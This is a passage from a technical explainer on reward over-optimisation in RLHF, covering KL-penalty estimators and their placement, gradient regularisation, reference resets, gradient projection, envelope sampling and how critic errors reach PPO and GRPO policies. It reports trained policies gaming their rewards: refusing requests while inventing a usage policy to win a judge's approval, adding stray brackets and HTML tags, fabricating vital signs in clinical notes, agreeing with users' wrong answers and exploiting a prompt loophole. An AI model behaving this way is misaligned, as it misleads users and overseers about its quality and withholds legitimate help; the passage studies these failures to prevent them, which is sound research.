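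They also rewrite the gain as a covariance over the reference policy's responses. This version works for any reward, including one that training does not optimise. For the true reward, it is

E_π⋆[u] − E_ref[u] = Cov_ref(u, exp(r/β)/Z)

If developers can score a sample of the reference policy's responses for both proxy and true reward, they can estimate the optimal policy's true reward at every β, including the point where it starts to fall, without training anything. But the estimate can only account for responses that appear in the sample. Response C, with a probability of 1%, would appear about 100 times in 10,000 samples. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would have only a 1% chance of appearing, so the estimate would almost certainly miss the proxy's error on it.

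The researchers estimated the frontier for a 1-billion-parameter model on summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter model on a safety task. About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β needed more. Best-of-n sampling stayed on or near the frontier for n up to 10,000, while PPO and GRPO fell well below it at every KL divergence tested. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward. However, the reward on the frontier is the reward model's score, so a method can lie on the frontier and still over-optimise.

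The gap between optimising the true reward and optimising the proxy depends on exp(e/β), where e is the proxy's error and β is the strength of the KL penalty, so weakening the penalty magnifies the effect of errors exponentially. An error of 6 points multiplies a response's weight by 20 when β = 2 and by about 163,000 when β = 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging m independently trained reward models shrinks the gap at a rate of 1/√m if the rewards are bounded and the models' errors average to zero. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same data.

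## Does the KL penalty limit exploitation in actual training?

The guarantees discussed so far assume an exact KL divergence or an exact optimum. A training run instead estimates the divergence from sampled responses, computes a gradient from that estimate, and stops after a limited number of steps. One way of computing the gradient doesn't pull the policy towards the reference at all, so a run can include a "KL penalty" that only adds noise.

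### Three distances called KL

Researchers use "KL" for the current policy's distance from three different policies. The objective and the guarantees use its distance from the fixed reference policy. The distance from the previous version of the policy measures the size of one update, which PPO limits by clipping. The distance from the policy that generated the training responses measures how out of date the data are.

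In ordinary PPO, the previous version of the policy also generated the responses, so update size and data age are equivalent. They differ in asynchronous training, where some machines keep generating responses while others update the policy, because the policy may have changed several times before a response is used for training.

Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy also makes the distance from the starting policy grow much more slowly, even with β = 0. A run "without a KL penalty" may therefore still be constrained.

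### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training code estimates the divergence from the reference using the responses it has sampled. For each sampled token, let

q = π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) / π(yₜ | sₜ)

The two most common estimators are

K1 = −log q

K3 = q − 1 − log q

K1 is log(π/π_ref), the term averaged in the definition of KL divergence. K3 adds q − 1, where q = π_ref/π. The added term averages zero under the policy because the average of q is the sum of the reference probabilities, which is 1. Both estimators therefore have the right average, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less.

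Suppose the only possible tokens are A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives each token 0.5, so the true divergence is 0.193 nats. K1 is 0.470 when the policy samples A and −0.916 when it samples B. K3 is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B. Both estimators average 0.193 under the policy, but the standard deviation is 0.55 for K1 and 0.20 for K3.

### Why the placement of the penalty matters

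Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the training loss. In the reward, the estimate is just a number, and training makes tokens with a high estimate less likely. In the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself while holding the sampled tokens fixed. The correct gradient needs both effects, because changing the policy changes both the estimate for each token and how often each token appears. For either estimator k,

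∇E[k] = E[k ∇log π] + E[∇k]

Placing the estimate in the reward supplies only E[k ∇log π], and placing it in the loss supplies only E[∇k].

For K1, the missing term makes all the difference. The reference is fixed, so ∇K1 = ∇log π, and the average of this over the policy's own samples is

E[∇log π] = Σ π · (∇π/π) = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

K1 in the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient but, on average, does not move the policy towards the reference, however large β is. In the two-token example, its derivative with respect to the probability of A is 1.25 when the policy samples A and −5 when it samples B, and these average to zero when weighted by how often the policy samples each token. K1 in the reward does give the right gradient on average, because the term it leaves out averages to zero.

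Using K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π) at each token, rather than that of the usual KL(π‖π_ref). The forward divergence is large when the policy gives very low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference, whereas the usual one mainly penalises giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the reference. Both pull the policy towards the reference, but with different strength. GRPO uses K3 in the loss, so the formula for π⋆ and the guarantees based on it don't strictly apply to a GRPO run, even one that converges.

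Subtracting K3 from the reward can move the policy further from the reference. In the example, K3 is higher for B than for A, so the penalty discourages B, which the policy already produces less often than the reference does.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects and papers differentiate through a KL estimate in this way, which generally gives the wrong gradient. They identified a second error, which is to treat each token separately. This gives only part of the gradient, because it omits an early token's effect on which contexts come later, and so on how much divergence builds up there.

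### The four combinations in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations. They first used a tiny model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the true gradient. K1 in the reward was the only combination with low bias, and K3 in the reward had the highest bias. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with an automatic answer check as the reward and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

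The gradient column below comes from the two-token example. A positive number means the penalty moves the probability of A back towards the reference.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient in the example | Correct on average? | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | 1.39 | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | No | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.49 | No | Full or partial collapse |
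| K3 in the loss | 1.88 | No | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss destabilised Llama's training at every β except 0.1, and Qwen's at some values of β. Where training stayed stable, Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty, which is expected because the gradient of the K1 term averages to zero. Putting K3 in the reward led to full or partial collapse at every β in both models.

K1 in the reward produced better models than K3 in the loss, the other stable combination. After 250 steps with β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was higher by an average of 6.2% on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's gains were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences. These percentages are relative, so the gains in percentage points are smaller.

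Placing the same estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. With β = 0.1 and 150 steps, Shah and colleagues found that K3 in both places did best on the science questions and K1 in the reward did best in mathematics. Every combination with a correct gradient beat K3 in the loss alone, but the researchers couldn't explain the difference in accuracy. K3 in the loss kept the forward divergence lower, and K1 in the reward kept the policy's choices less random, but neither fact accounts for it.

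The asynchronous runs gave a stronger reason to use a penalty. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β at only 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward. It stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern in mathematics at an asynchrony level of 10, and K1 in the reward again gave the better final model. Theory doesn't explain this ranking, because no combination has a correct gradient when the data come from an older policy.

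These experiments concern stability and accuracy, not exploitation, because the researchers treat the answer check as exact. With this check, a weaker penalty (smaller β) gave higher accuracy for both stable combinations, and the best run on a code-reasoning task had no penalty.

### The penalty and the true reward

Testing for exploitation requires a flawed proxy and a separate measure of quality. Gao and colleagues had both in their gold reward model experiment. They added a KL penalty to the reward and varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each.

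With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped drifting at a smaller KL divergence, but the true reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty. An unpenalised run stopped at the same divergence would therefore have achieved the same true reward.

At a given divergence, penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones. This makes sense, since the penalised objective favours policies that gain more proxy reward per nat. But the true reward didn't rise with it, so all of the extra proxy reward was error. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they couldn't explain why PPO's indirect slowing of divergence seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

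More recent work with AI judges also found little benefit from the KL penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. They then trained policies against the smaller judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, leaving out the KL penalty by default because they hadn't seen it improve performance. Judges that gave a score without first reasoning led to over-optimisation.

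A policy can also get a high gold score by exploiting the gold judge. In the same study, policies trained against judges that reasoned before judging scored very well with the gold judge by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model used this strategy to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

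### Gradient regularisation

The strongest evidence that a KL penalty limits exploitation comes from a paper that proposes replacing it, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). Its premise is that exploits are often sharp peaks in the proxy reward, while genuine quality should change more gradually. For example, a judge may give a high score to a strange piece of formatting but a low score to a slightly different version.

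Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than a, but the proxy's scores differ by more than some larger number b in a share P of the similar pairs that the policy produces. The proxy must be wrong about those pairs. Its average loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 [s(b) − s(a)]² P

where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With a = 1, b = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.01. A policy that avoids sharp peaks makes P smaller, which removes this source of error.

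To find flatter regions, they add a penalty on the size of the gradient and maximise

E[r] − γ ‖∇E[r]‖²

where γ sets the strength. The software computes the gradient, takes a tiny trial step along it, and computes the gradient again with the same responses. The difference between the two gradients provides the correction. This needs a second pass through the policy but no reference model. In one set-up, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

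Their first comparison used AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final responses against reference answers. The table gives win rates for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The researchers tuned the strength of each method and stopped every run early according to its win rate during training.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
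| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation performed best at every model size, but the KL penalty had already provided much of the improvement over unregularised training. The researchers also repeated the whole process at 1.5 billion parameters with new starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three repeats, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. The choice of starting policy and reward model mattered far more, with win rates under the KL penalty ranging from 25.1% to 38.5% across the repeats.

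In the second comparison, Qwen2.5 models solved grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The reward came either from a rule-based check or from a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that could see the correct answer. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows the true accuracy at the end of training.

| Method | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
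| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the judge and the larger policy, unregularised training destroyed almost all of the model's ability, and the KL penalty prevented this. The researchers saw unregularised policies exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and new HTML tags. With the rule-based check, the penalty did not help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. The penalty's value therefore depended on how easily the policy could exploit the reward.

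The comparison with gradient regularisation is less certain than it looks in the tables, because a better KL penalty might have closed some of the gap. Ackermann and colleagues placed the KL penalty in the loss, where both K1 and K3 give a biased gradient, and didn't try the placement that worked best for Shah and colleagues. In the GSM8K runs they also fixed β without tuning it, although they didn't tune γ either.

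Their theory also has gaps. It assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens, and it doesn't cover errors that form a broad, flat region. A judge that always favours longer answers might have such an error, and gradient regularisation could then lead the policy towards it. In their runs, the gradient grew at about the time exploitation began, so it could be a useful warning sign, though not for flat errors.

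### Resetting the reference

Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1. In theory, this should be the same as using a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k fully converged rounds the policy is proportional to

π_ref exp(r/β)ᵏ = π_ref exp(r/(β/k))

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/k towards the original reference.

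Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. They reset the reference every 200 steps and compared this with keeping the reference fixed, tuning β separately for each. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. They didn't help Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had a win rate of 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

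Under this equivalence, a run that resets the reference and uses β = 0.3 should match a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06 after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the true reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β matched the run with resets, and neither did a schedule that weakened β in step with the resets.

Two runs with the same theoretical optimum and similar proxy rewards can differ in true reward, because the path training takes also matters. The researchers attribute the benefit of the resets to flatness. After each reset, the gradient jumped and then shrank as the reward levelled off, while the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. Longer rounds worked better but took more computation.

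The benefit didn't carry over to AlpacaFarm, where resets gave win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%, about the same as an ordinary KL penalty for the two smaller models and worse for the largest. Resets also remove the limit on total drift, because each round restricts the policy only relative to where that round began. A guarantee based on the distance from the original reference therefore weakens with every reset.

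### Projecting updates onto trusted directions

Another way to control the route training takes is to restrict the directions in which the model's parameters can change. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main direction of change stays fairly constant in clean training but turns when a policy learns an exploit. On a scale where 1 means the direction did not change, the similarity of the main directions between steps 20 and 80 averaged around 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with exploitation.

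Their method first trains the model briefly on clean examples. For each weight matrix, it records the change and finds the K directions in the layer's output that account for most of it. These form the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

where the diagonal matrix Λ gives more weight to directions that mattered more in the clean training. Any part of the gradient outside the trusted directions disappears.

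Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt and measured the true reward on versions without the loophole. Every run had a KL penalty with β = 0.001. The comparison includes sharpness-aware minimisation, an older method that also favours flat regions.

| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 pass over the data | After 2 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
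| KL penalty only | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| With gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| With sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| With projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| With projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| With projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With only the KL penalty, the policy was exploiting the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. The penalty was almost certainly too weak to stop this, because at β = 0.001 a policy that always does something the reference policy does 1% of the time loses less than 0.005 points of reward. The result shows that a nominal penalty offers no protection, but not how well a stronger one would work.

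Gradient regularisation only delayed the collapse here, so its success on GSM8K may not extend to every exploit. A loophole that works on every prompt may be a broad, flat error, which the theory behind gradient regularisation doesn't cover, but Deng and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their own evidence is preliminary because it comes from one model and one kind of loophole. Their method also needs clean examples that teach the right directions, and a small K may prevent the policy from learning anything very different from those examples.

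### Envelope sampling

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) correct an AI judge before KL-regularised training begins, whereas the methods discussed so far leave the reward's errors in place. They assume that experts can label only a few responses and ask which ones to label.

Labelling ordinary samples from the reference policy misses rare responses that the judge overrates, and these are the ones that training will make common. Suppose that u is the true reward, r is the corrected judge, and ρ is the distribution from which the labelled responses come. If training reaches the exact optimum for r, its shortfall on the KL-regularised true objective is at most

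C · Var_ρ(u − r) / (2β)

The variance measures the corrected judge's remaining errors on responses from ρ. C is the largest factor by which any response can be more common under an optimal policy than under ρ, considering the optimal policies for r, for u and for every weighted average of the two. If a response has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under ρ but 50% under one of these policies, C is at least 500,000, and the formula guarantees almost nothing. If ρ instead gives that response a probability of 25%, the response requires a C of only 2.

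Envelope sampling chooses ρ to make the worst possible C as small as it can be. It considers every reward function within a certain distance of the current judge, finds the highest probability that any of their optimal policies would give each response, and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. For a response with probability p under the policy optimised against the current judge, the result before rescaling is

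p / (p + (1 − p) exp(−σ/β))

where σ is the largest correction to the judge's score that the method allows for. If σ = 1 and β = 0.25, a response with p = 0.5 gets 0.98 and one with p = 0.001 gets 0.05. The method therefore looks mainly where the flawed judge would lead the policy, but it greatly increases the share of rarer responses. In practice, developers can generate responses from the judge-optimised policy and keep each one with a probability that depends on p.

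In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs.

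When the eight notes came from the original policy, that share rose to 19.8% after training, and the quality score fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the notes came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0% and quality rose to 0.658. The difference in quality was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Training against the better judge thus avoided harm but barely improved on the untrained model.

A second experiment calculated the KL-regularised optimum exactly, so its result did not depend on the training algorithm. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. It could choose only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Even with the penalty correctly enforced, the model's error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7% at the optimum for β = 0.25.

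Correcting the judge on 256 labelled samples from the original policy left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those samples were correct answers. Using 256 envelope samples instead reduced the error rate to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 samples from the original policy.

Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward is close to the judge's, but they usually can't verify this. Their method also needs the policy that training against the flawed judge would produce, so developers may have to train against that judge once before they can correct it.

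### Recipes without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training on mathematics, argues that the restriction isn't necessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, to avoid exploitation. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped the penalty, but the developers of Kimi K2 kept it.

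A penalty would slow learning because the policy needs to move far from the reference, but whether it is safe to remove the penalty depends on the answer check. If the check accepts only correct answers, the policy has nothing to exploit and the penalty mainly lowers accuracy, as it did in the code-reasoning run and for the smaller GSM8K model. If the check systematically accepts some wrong answers, removing the penalty also removes a possible defence against exploiting those errors. Training without the penalty also saves the memory a reference model would use.

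Even when every score is correct, a mathematics check doesn't measure whether the model can still do other tasks. *APO* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, compared training with and without the KL penalty. The model trained without the penalty learned faster and scored higher for most of the run on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, but its score later declined. The score of the model trained with the penalty rose steadily, and that model did better on general benchmarks throughout. *APO* attributes the decline to the model forgetting what it knew before. The penalty can therefore be worth using to preserve other abilities or, as in the asynchronous runs, to keep training stable.

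### When early stopping would do as well

Early stopping can replace the penalty when the true reward depends only on how far the policy has moved, as Gao and colleagues found. Developers can check this by plotting true reward against KL divergence for runs with and without a penalty. If the curves coincide, the best saved version from the unpenalised run is as good as the final policy from a run with the best β. Finding it also takes less compute, because one run contains every possible stopping point, while each value of β needs its own run. Both approaches need a measure of quality independent of the reward model.

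Stopping training at the right moment would also have achieved most of what the more complex methods did in the loophole experiment. The highest true reward was 0.505 with the weak penalty alone and 0.541 with the best projection. But exploitation began within about 50 steps, so the developers would have had to measure true quality often.

The AlpacaFarm runs are the clearest case where early stopping was not enough. All of them stopped early, yet the 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons without a penalty and 52.8% with one. The penalty must therefore have improved the policy as well as any effect it had on the length of the run. The difference from the 2022 result may come from the training algorithm. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which also limits each update, while Ackermann and colleagues made a single update per batch with Dr. GRPO, where clipping has no effect. Their unpenalised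 runs therefore lacked PPO's limit on each update. Nobody has tested whether this explains the disagreement.

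## How do a critic's errors reach the policy?

In PPO, errors can come from the critic as well as the reward, because the policy learns from advantages, which depend on the critic's predictions. A reward error is a mistake about what the designers want, whereas a critic error is a mistake about what score the policy will get. Either can teach the policy unintended behaviour, and correcting one does not correct the other.

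### A perfect critic of a wrong reward

Even an exact critic does not protect the policy from a wrong reward, as the three-response example showed. The bad response C has an advantage of 1.93 under the reference policy, measured after the opening it shares with B. This is the sum of two parts. The true reward contributes −3.87, because C's true reward is −3 and the average from that point is 0.87. The reward model's error contributes +5.80, because the model overrates C by 6 points and the average continuation by only 0.20.

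A better critic can't repair a flawed reward, and it may help the policy exploit the flaw faster by giving it a clearer signal about how to raise the proxy reward. Qi and colleagues saw something similar with a correct reward. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems and showed the reference answers to the critic but not the policy. With the answers, the critic's explained variance was higher and the training reward rose faster, but accuracy on a separate mathematics competition peaked earlier and then declined. The decline came from overfitting to a small set of problems, so the result only suggests what would happen with a flawed reward.

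### The error that bootstrapping adds

Now take the reward as given and let the critic be wrong. Write its prediction as V(s) + e(s), where V is the exact value and e is the critic's error, which is zero after the end of the response. (In the discussion of KL guarantees, e stood for the reward's error.) Each one-step change in the GAE formula then gains e(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ), so the advantage estimate gains

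Σₗ λˡ [e(sₜ₊₁₊ₗ) − e(sₜ₊ₗ)] = −e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) Σₗ λˡ e(sₜ₊₁₊ₗ)

where l runs from 0 to the end of the response. The right-hand side follows because each later error appears twice, with weight λˡ when the response enters the state and −λˡ⁺¹ when it leaves.

The first term, −e(sₜ), is fixed before the policy chooses its token. Its contribution to the expected gradient is −e(sₜ) E[∇log π], which is zero for the same reason that K1 in the loss has no average effect. It still adds noise to individual gradient estimates, and it can also have some effect in PPO after the first update on a batch, because clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently.

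The second term rewards tokens that lead to states the critic overrates and penalises tokens that lead to states it underrates. When λ = 1, this term is zero, so the expected gradient is correct however wrong the critic is, as Schulman and colleagues showed in their GAE paper.

Suppose a token leads into a stretch of 20 tokens that the critic overrates by 0.2. With λ = 0.95, the token's false advantage is

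0.05 × 0.2 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95¹⁹) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 0.13

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the token appears to have raised the chance of success by 13 percentage points, although it had no effect. The table gives the false advantage for other settings.

| λ | Overrated for 20 tokens | For 100 tokens | For 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.128 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
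| 0.99 | 0.036 | 0.127 | 0.200 |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.126 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even when λ is close to 1, most of a critic's error can therefore reach the policy if the error lasts for enough tokens. This matters for models that reason over thousands of tokens.

Schulman and colleagues also interpret GAE as reward shaping, in which the critic's predictions act as extra rewards along the way. In the example, the token that enters the overrated stretch gets a bonus of 0.2, and there is a penalty of 0.2 when the response leaves the stretch. With λ = 1, the two cancel in the first token's advantage. With λ = 0.95, the penalty counts for only 0.07 because it comes 20 tokens later, which leaves the same false credit of 0.13.

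Wei and colleagues point out that a larger batch of responses averages out sampling noise, but the critic's errors still bias the direction of the average gradient.

Some critic errors weaken good signals without creating false ones. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that critics' predictions often stay comparatively flat where the actual value changes sharply. If a good step raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9 but the critic's prediction doesn't rise until 20 tokens later, the step's average advantage at λ = 0.95 is about 0.14 instead of 0.4.

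### A critic that taught the policy to stop early

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that bootstrapping from a wrong critic changed the behaviour of a real model. As is common, they initialised the critic from a reward model. That reward model had learned to score only finished responses and tended to give less complete text a lower score, so the critic's predictions were too low early in a response. With λ = 0.95, the policy's answers became much shorter early in training, and its accuracy on competition mathematics fell. The reward was unlikely to favour short responses, because it came from a rule-based check of the final answer.

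Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortening to the advantages of early tokens, which were too high because the critic's predictions rose along the response. But an advantage that is too high by the same amount whichever token the policy chooses doesn't change the expected gradient. The error formula suggests that responses shorten because the critic's error is zero once the response ends, while continuing leads through prefixes that the critic underrates. If it underrates each of the next 100 prefixes by 0.4, continuing is wrongly penalised by almost 0.4 relative to stopping at once.

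The paper also states that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient, but this is true only of the prediction subtracted at the current token. The later predictions, which remain in the paper's formula whenever λ is below 1, can add bias.

### How a changing policy finds the critic's mistakes

In that experiment the error was there from the start, but a policy can also move towards errors as it learns. Suppose ten possible next steps in a solution are equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. On average, the critic overrates the step it rates highest by about 0.15. An update that favours highly rated steps therefore favours overrated ones. The policy then writes prefixes that were rare in the critic's training data, and the critic may make new mistakes on them.

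This effect is well established outside language models. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed mathematically that updating a policy to maximise an approximate critic makes the value estimates too high, and measured clear overestimation on simulated walking and hopping robots. Its methods adjust each action directly in whatever direction raises the critic's output. Language-model training is less exposed to this effect because PPO uses the critic to reduce noise in a signal that still includes the observed score. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training a language model's policy directly through its critic remains unexplored.

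PPO also keeps retraining the critic, which reduces the errors that the policy exploits. If the policy starts visiting an overrated state more often, the critic trains on more responses that pass through that state and score lower than it predicted, so its prediction falls. For example, if each update removes a tenth of the error, an overestimate of 0.2 falls to 0.07 after ten updates, and the false advantage in the earlier example falls from 0.13 to about 0.04. The policy can still exploit an error for a while before retraining corrects it, and may find others in that time.

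Training does not correct errors in a frozen reward model. When the policy finds a response that the reward model overrates, the observed reward is that inflated score, so nothing in the training data contradicts it. Retraining the critic does not fix the error, because the critic only learns to predict the wrong score more accurately.

Training corrects some of the critic's errors more readily than others. If the critic underrates a promising approach, the policy uses it less, and the critic then trains on fewer of the outcomes that would correct the error. Correction works best when the critic trains on observed scores. With a bootstrapped target, the critic learns partly to predict its own earlier output. Qi and colleagues found that explained variance against such a target rose quickly towards 1 while training remained unstable.

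### How much weight a rare exploit gets

The choice between a critic and a group average also affects how strongly a single exploited reward counts. Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to a hard prompt. Fifteen fail honestly and score 0, and one contains an exploit that the verifier accepts, for a score of 1. The group's mean is 1/16 and its standard deviation is √15/16, so under GRPO the exploit's advantage is

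(1 − 1/16) / (√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9

Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantage is 0.94. When λ = 1, a critic that predicts 0.06 for the prompt gives the same advantage at the first token, 1 − 0.06 = 0.94.

These numbers matter mainly in comparison with those for other prompts in the batch. A correct response to a prompt that the policy solves half the time has an advantage of 1 under GRPO and 0.5 under Dr. GRPO or with the critic. The rare exploit therefore counts 3.9 times as much as that response under GRPO and 1.9 times as much under the other two methods.

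Most of the difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, so a developer can remove it without adding a critic. Many PPO implementations also divide, but by the standard deviation of all the advantages in a batch. This rescales every prompt equally, so it doesn't favour a rare exploit over other successes. But Qi and colleagues found that this division turns the remaining noise into large updates when the policy has nearly solved its training problems and the advantages are small.

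A critic can also change which tokens get the credit. Suppose it learns to recognise the exploit and raises its prediction to 0.9 halfway through the response. At λ = 1, the tokens before that point still have advantages of about 0.94, while those after it have about 0.1, so the policy learns most from the tokens that set up the exploit. Crediting the earlier tokens this way is desirable when the solution is good, but it also happens when the verifier accepts a bad one.

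### When a frozen critic becomes the reward

There is little direct evidence that language models exploit value models. The clearest comes from *Unlocking the Critic*, in which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a critic as the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its critic on mathematics, using a verifier to check about 560,000 responses. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy without a KL penalty, replacing the verifier's score with the critic's prediction at the last token.

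The critic did its original job well, scoring the correct response above the incorrect one in about 96% of pairs. But it was biased against longer responses. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between length and score was −0.43.

In the first run with the raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps. The critic's average score was 0.19 above the policy's true accuracy at the start and 0.70 above it at step 100. Accuracy on held-out problems had fallen 17 percentage points by step 100 and 32 by step 230.

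Li and colleagues then subtracted a correction for length from the score and varied the strength of the correction. The table gives each strength as the spread of the correction within a group of responses, relative to the critic's usual gap between correct and incorrect responses. Accuracy is on 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the starting policy scored 21.2% on them.

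| Reward | Steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic's score, no correction | 87 | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Correction at 16% strength | 141 | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Correction at 34% strength | 220 | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Correction at 56% strength | 257 | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Verifier | 300 | About 0 | 25.0% | 21.7% |

With the strongest correction, the policy learned to write longer responses instead of shorter ones. It briefly did better than the policy trained on the verifier, then fell below its own starting accuracy. By step 250, the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from fewer than 2 at the start. The critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true accuracy throughout this run, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem.

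Turning the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward prevented these failures. A response earned 1 if its corrected score exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so raising the score further above the threshold gained nothing. Three such runs lasted more than 300 steps without a collapse and performed about as well as training with the verifier. The share of responses accepted still rose relative to the true accuracy, from at most 1 percentage point above it at first to about 5 points above it by step 300. When the verifier scored a random half of the responses, the gap on the half the critic scored was only 2.6 points.

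In these runs, the critic's errors reached the policy through the reward, because the critic had become a frozen reward model. They didn't reach it through bootstrapping, because the runs used λ = 1. The results show that a critic can rank responses well and still have errors that a policy learns to exploit within 100 steps. They don't show how often this happens when the critic has its usual role and keeps learning from new outcomes. The comparison run with verifier labels kept training its critic, but it also used λ = 1, so it doesn't test this either.

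### Critics and groups under the same flawed reward

Another test for an effect is to train with and without a critic against the same imperfect reward. Zhu, Dou and colleagues did this in *VRPO* (2025) with an 8-billion-parameter model that answers phone calls on a user's behalf. The reward model learned from 36,000 labelled examples. GPT-4o judged the resulting conversations, and the table gives the average of three completion rates, which was 85.9% for the starting model.

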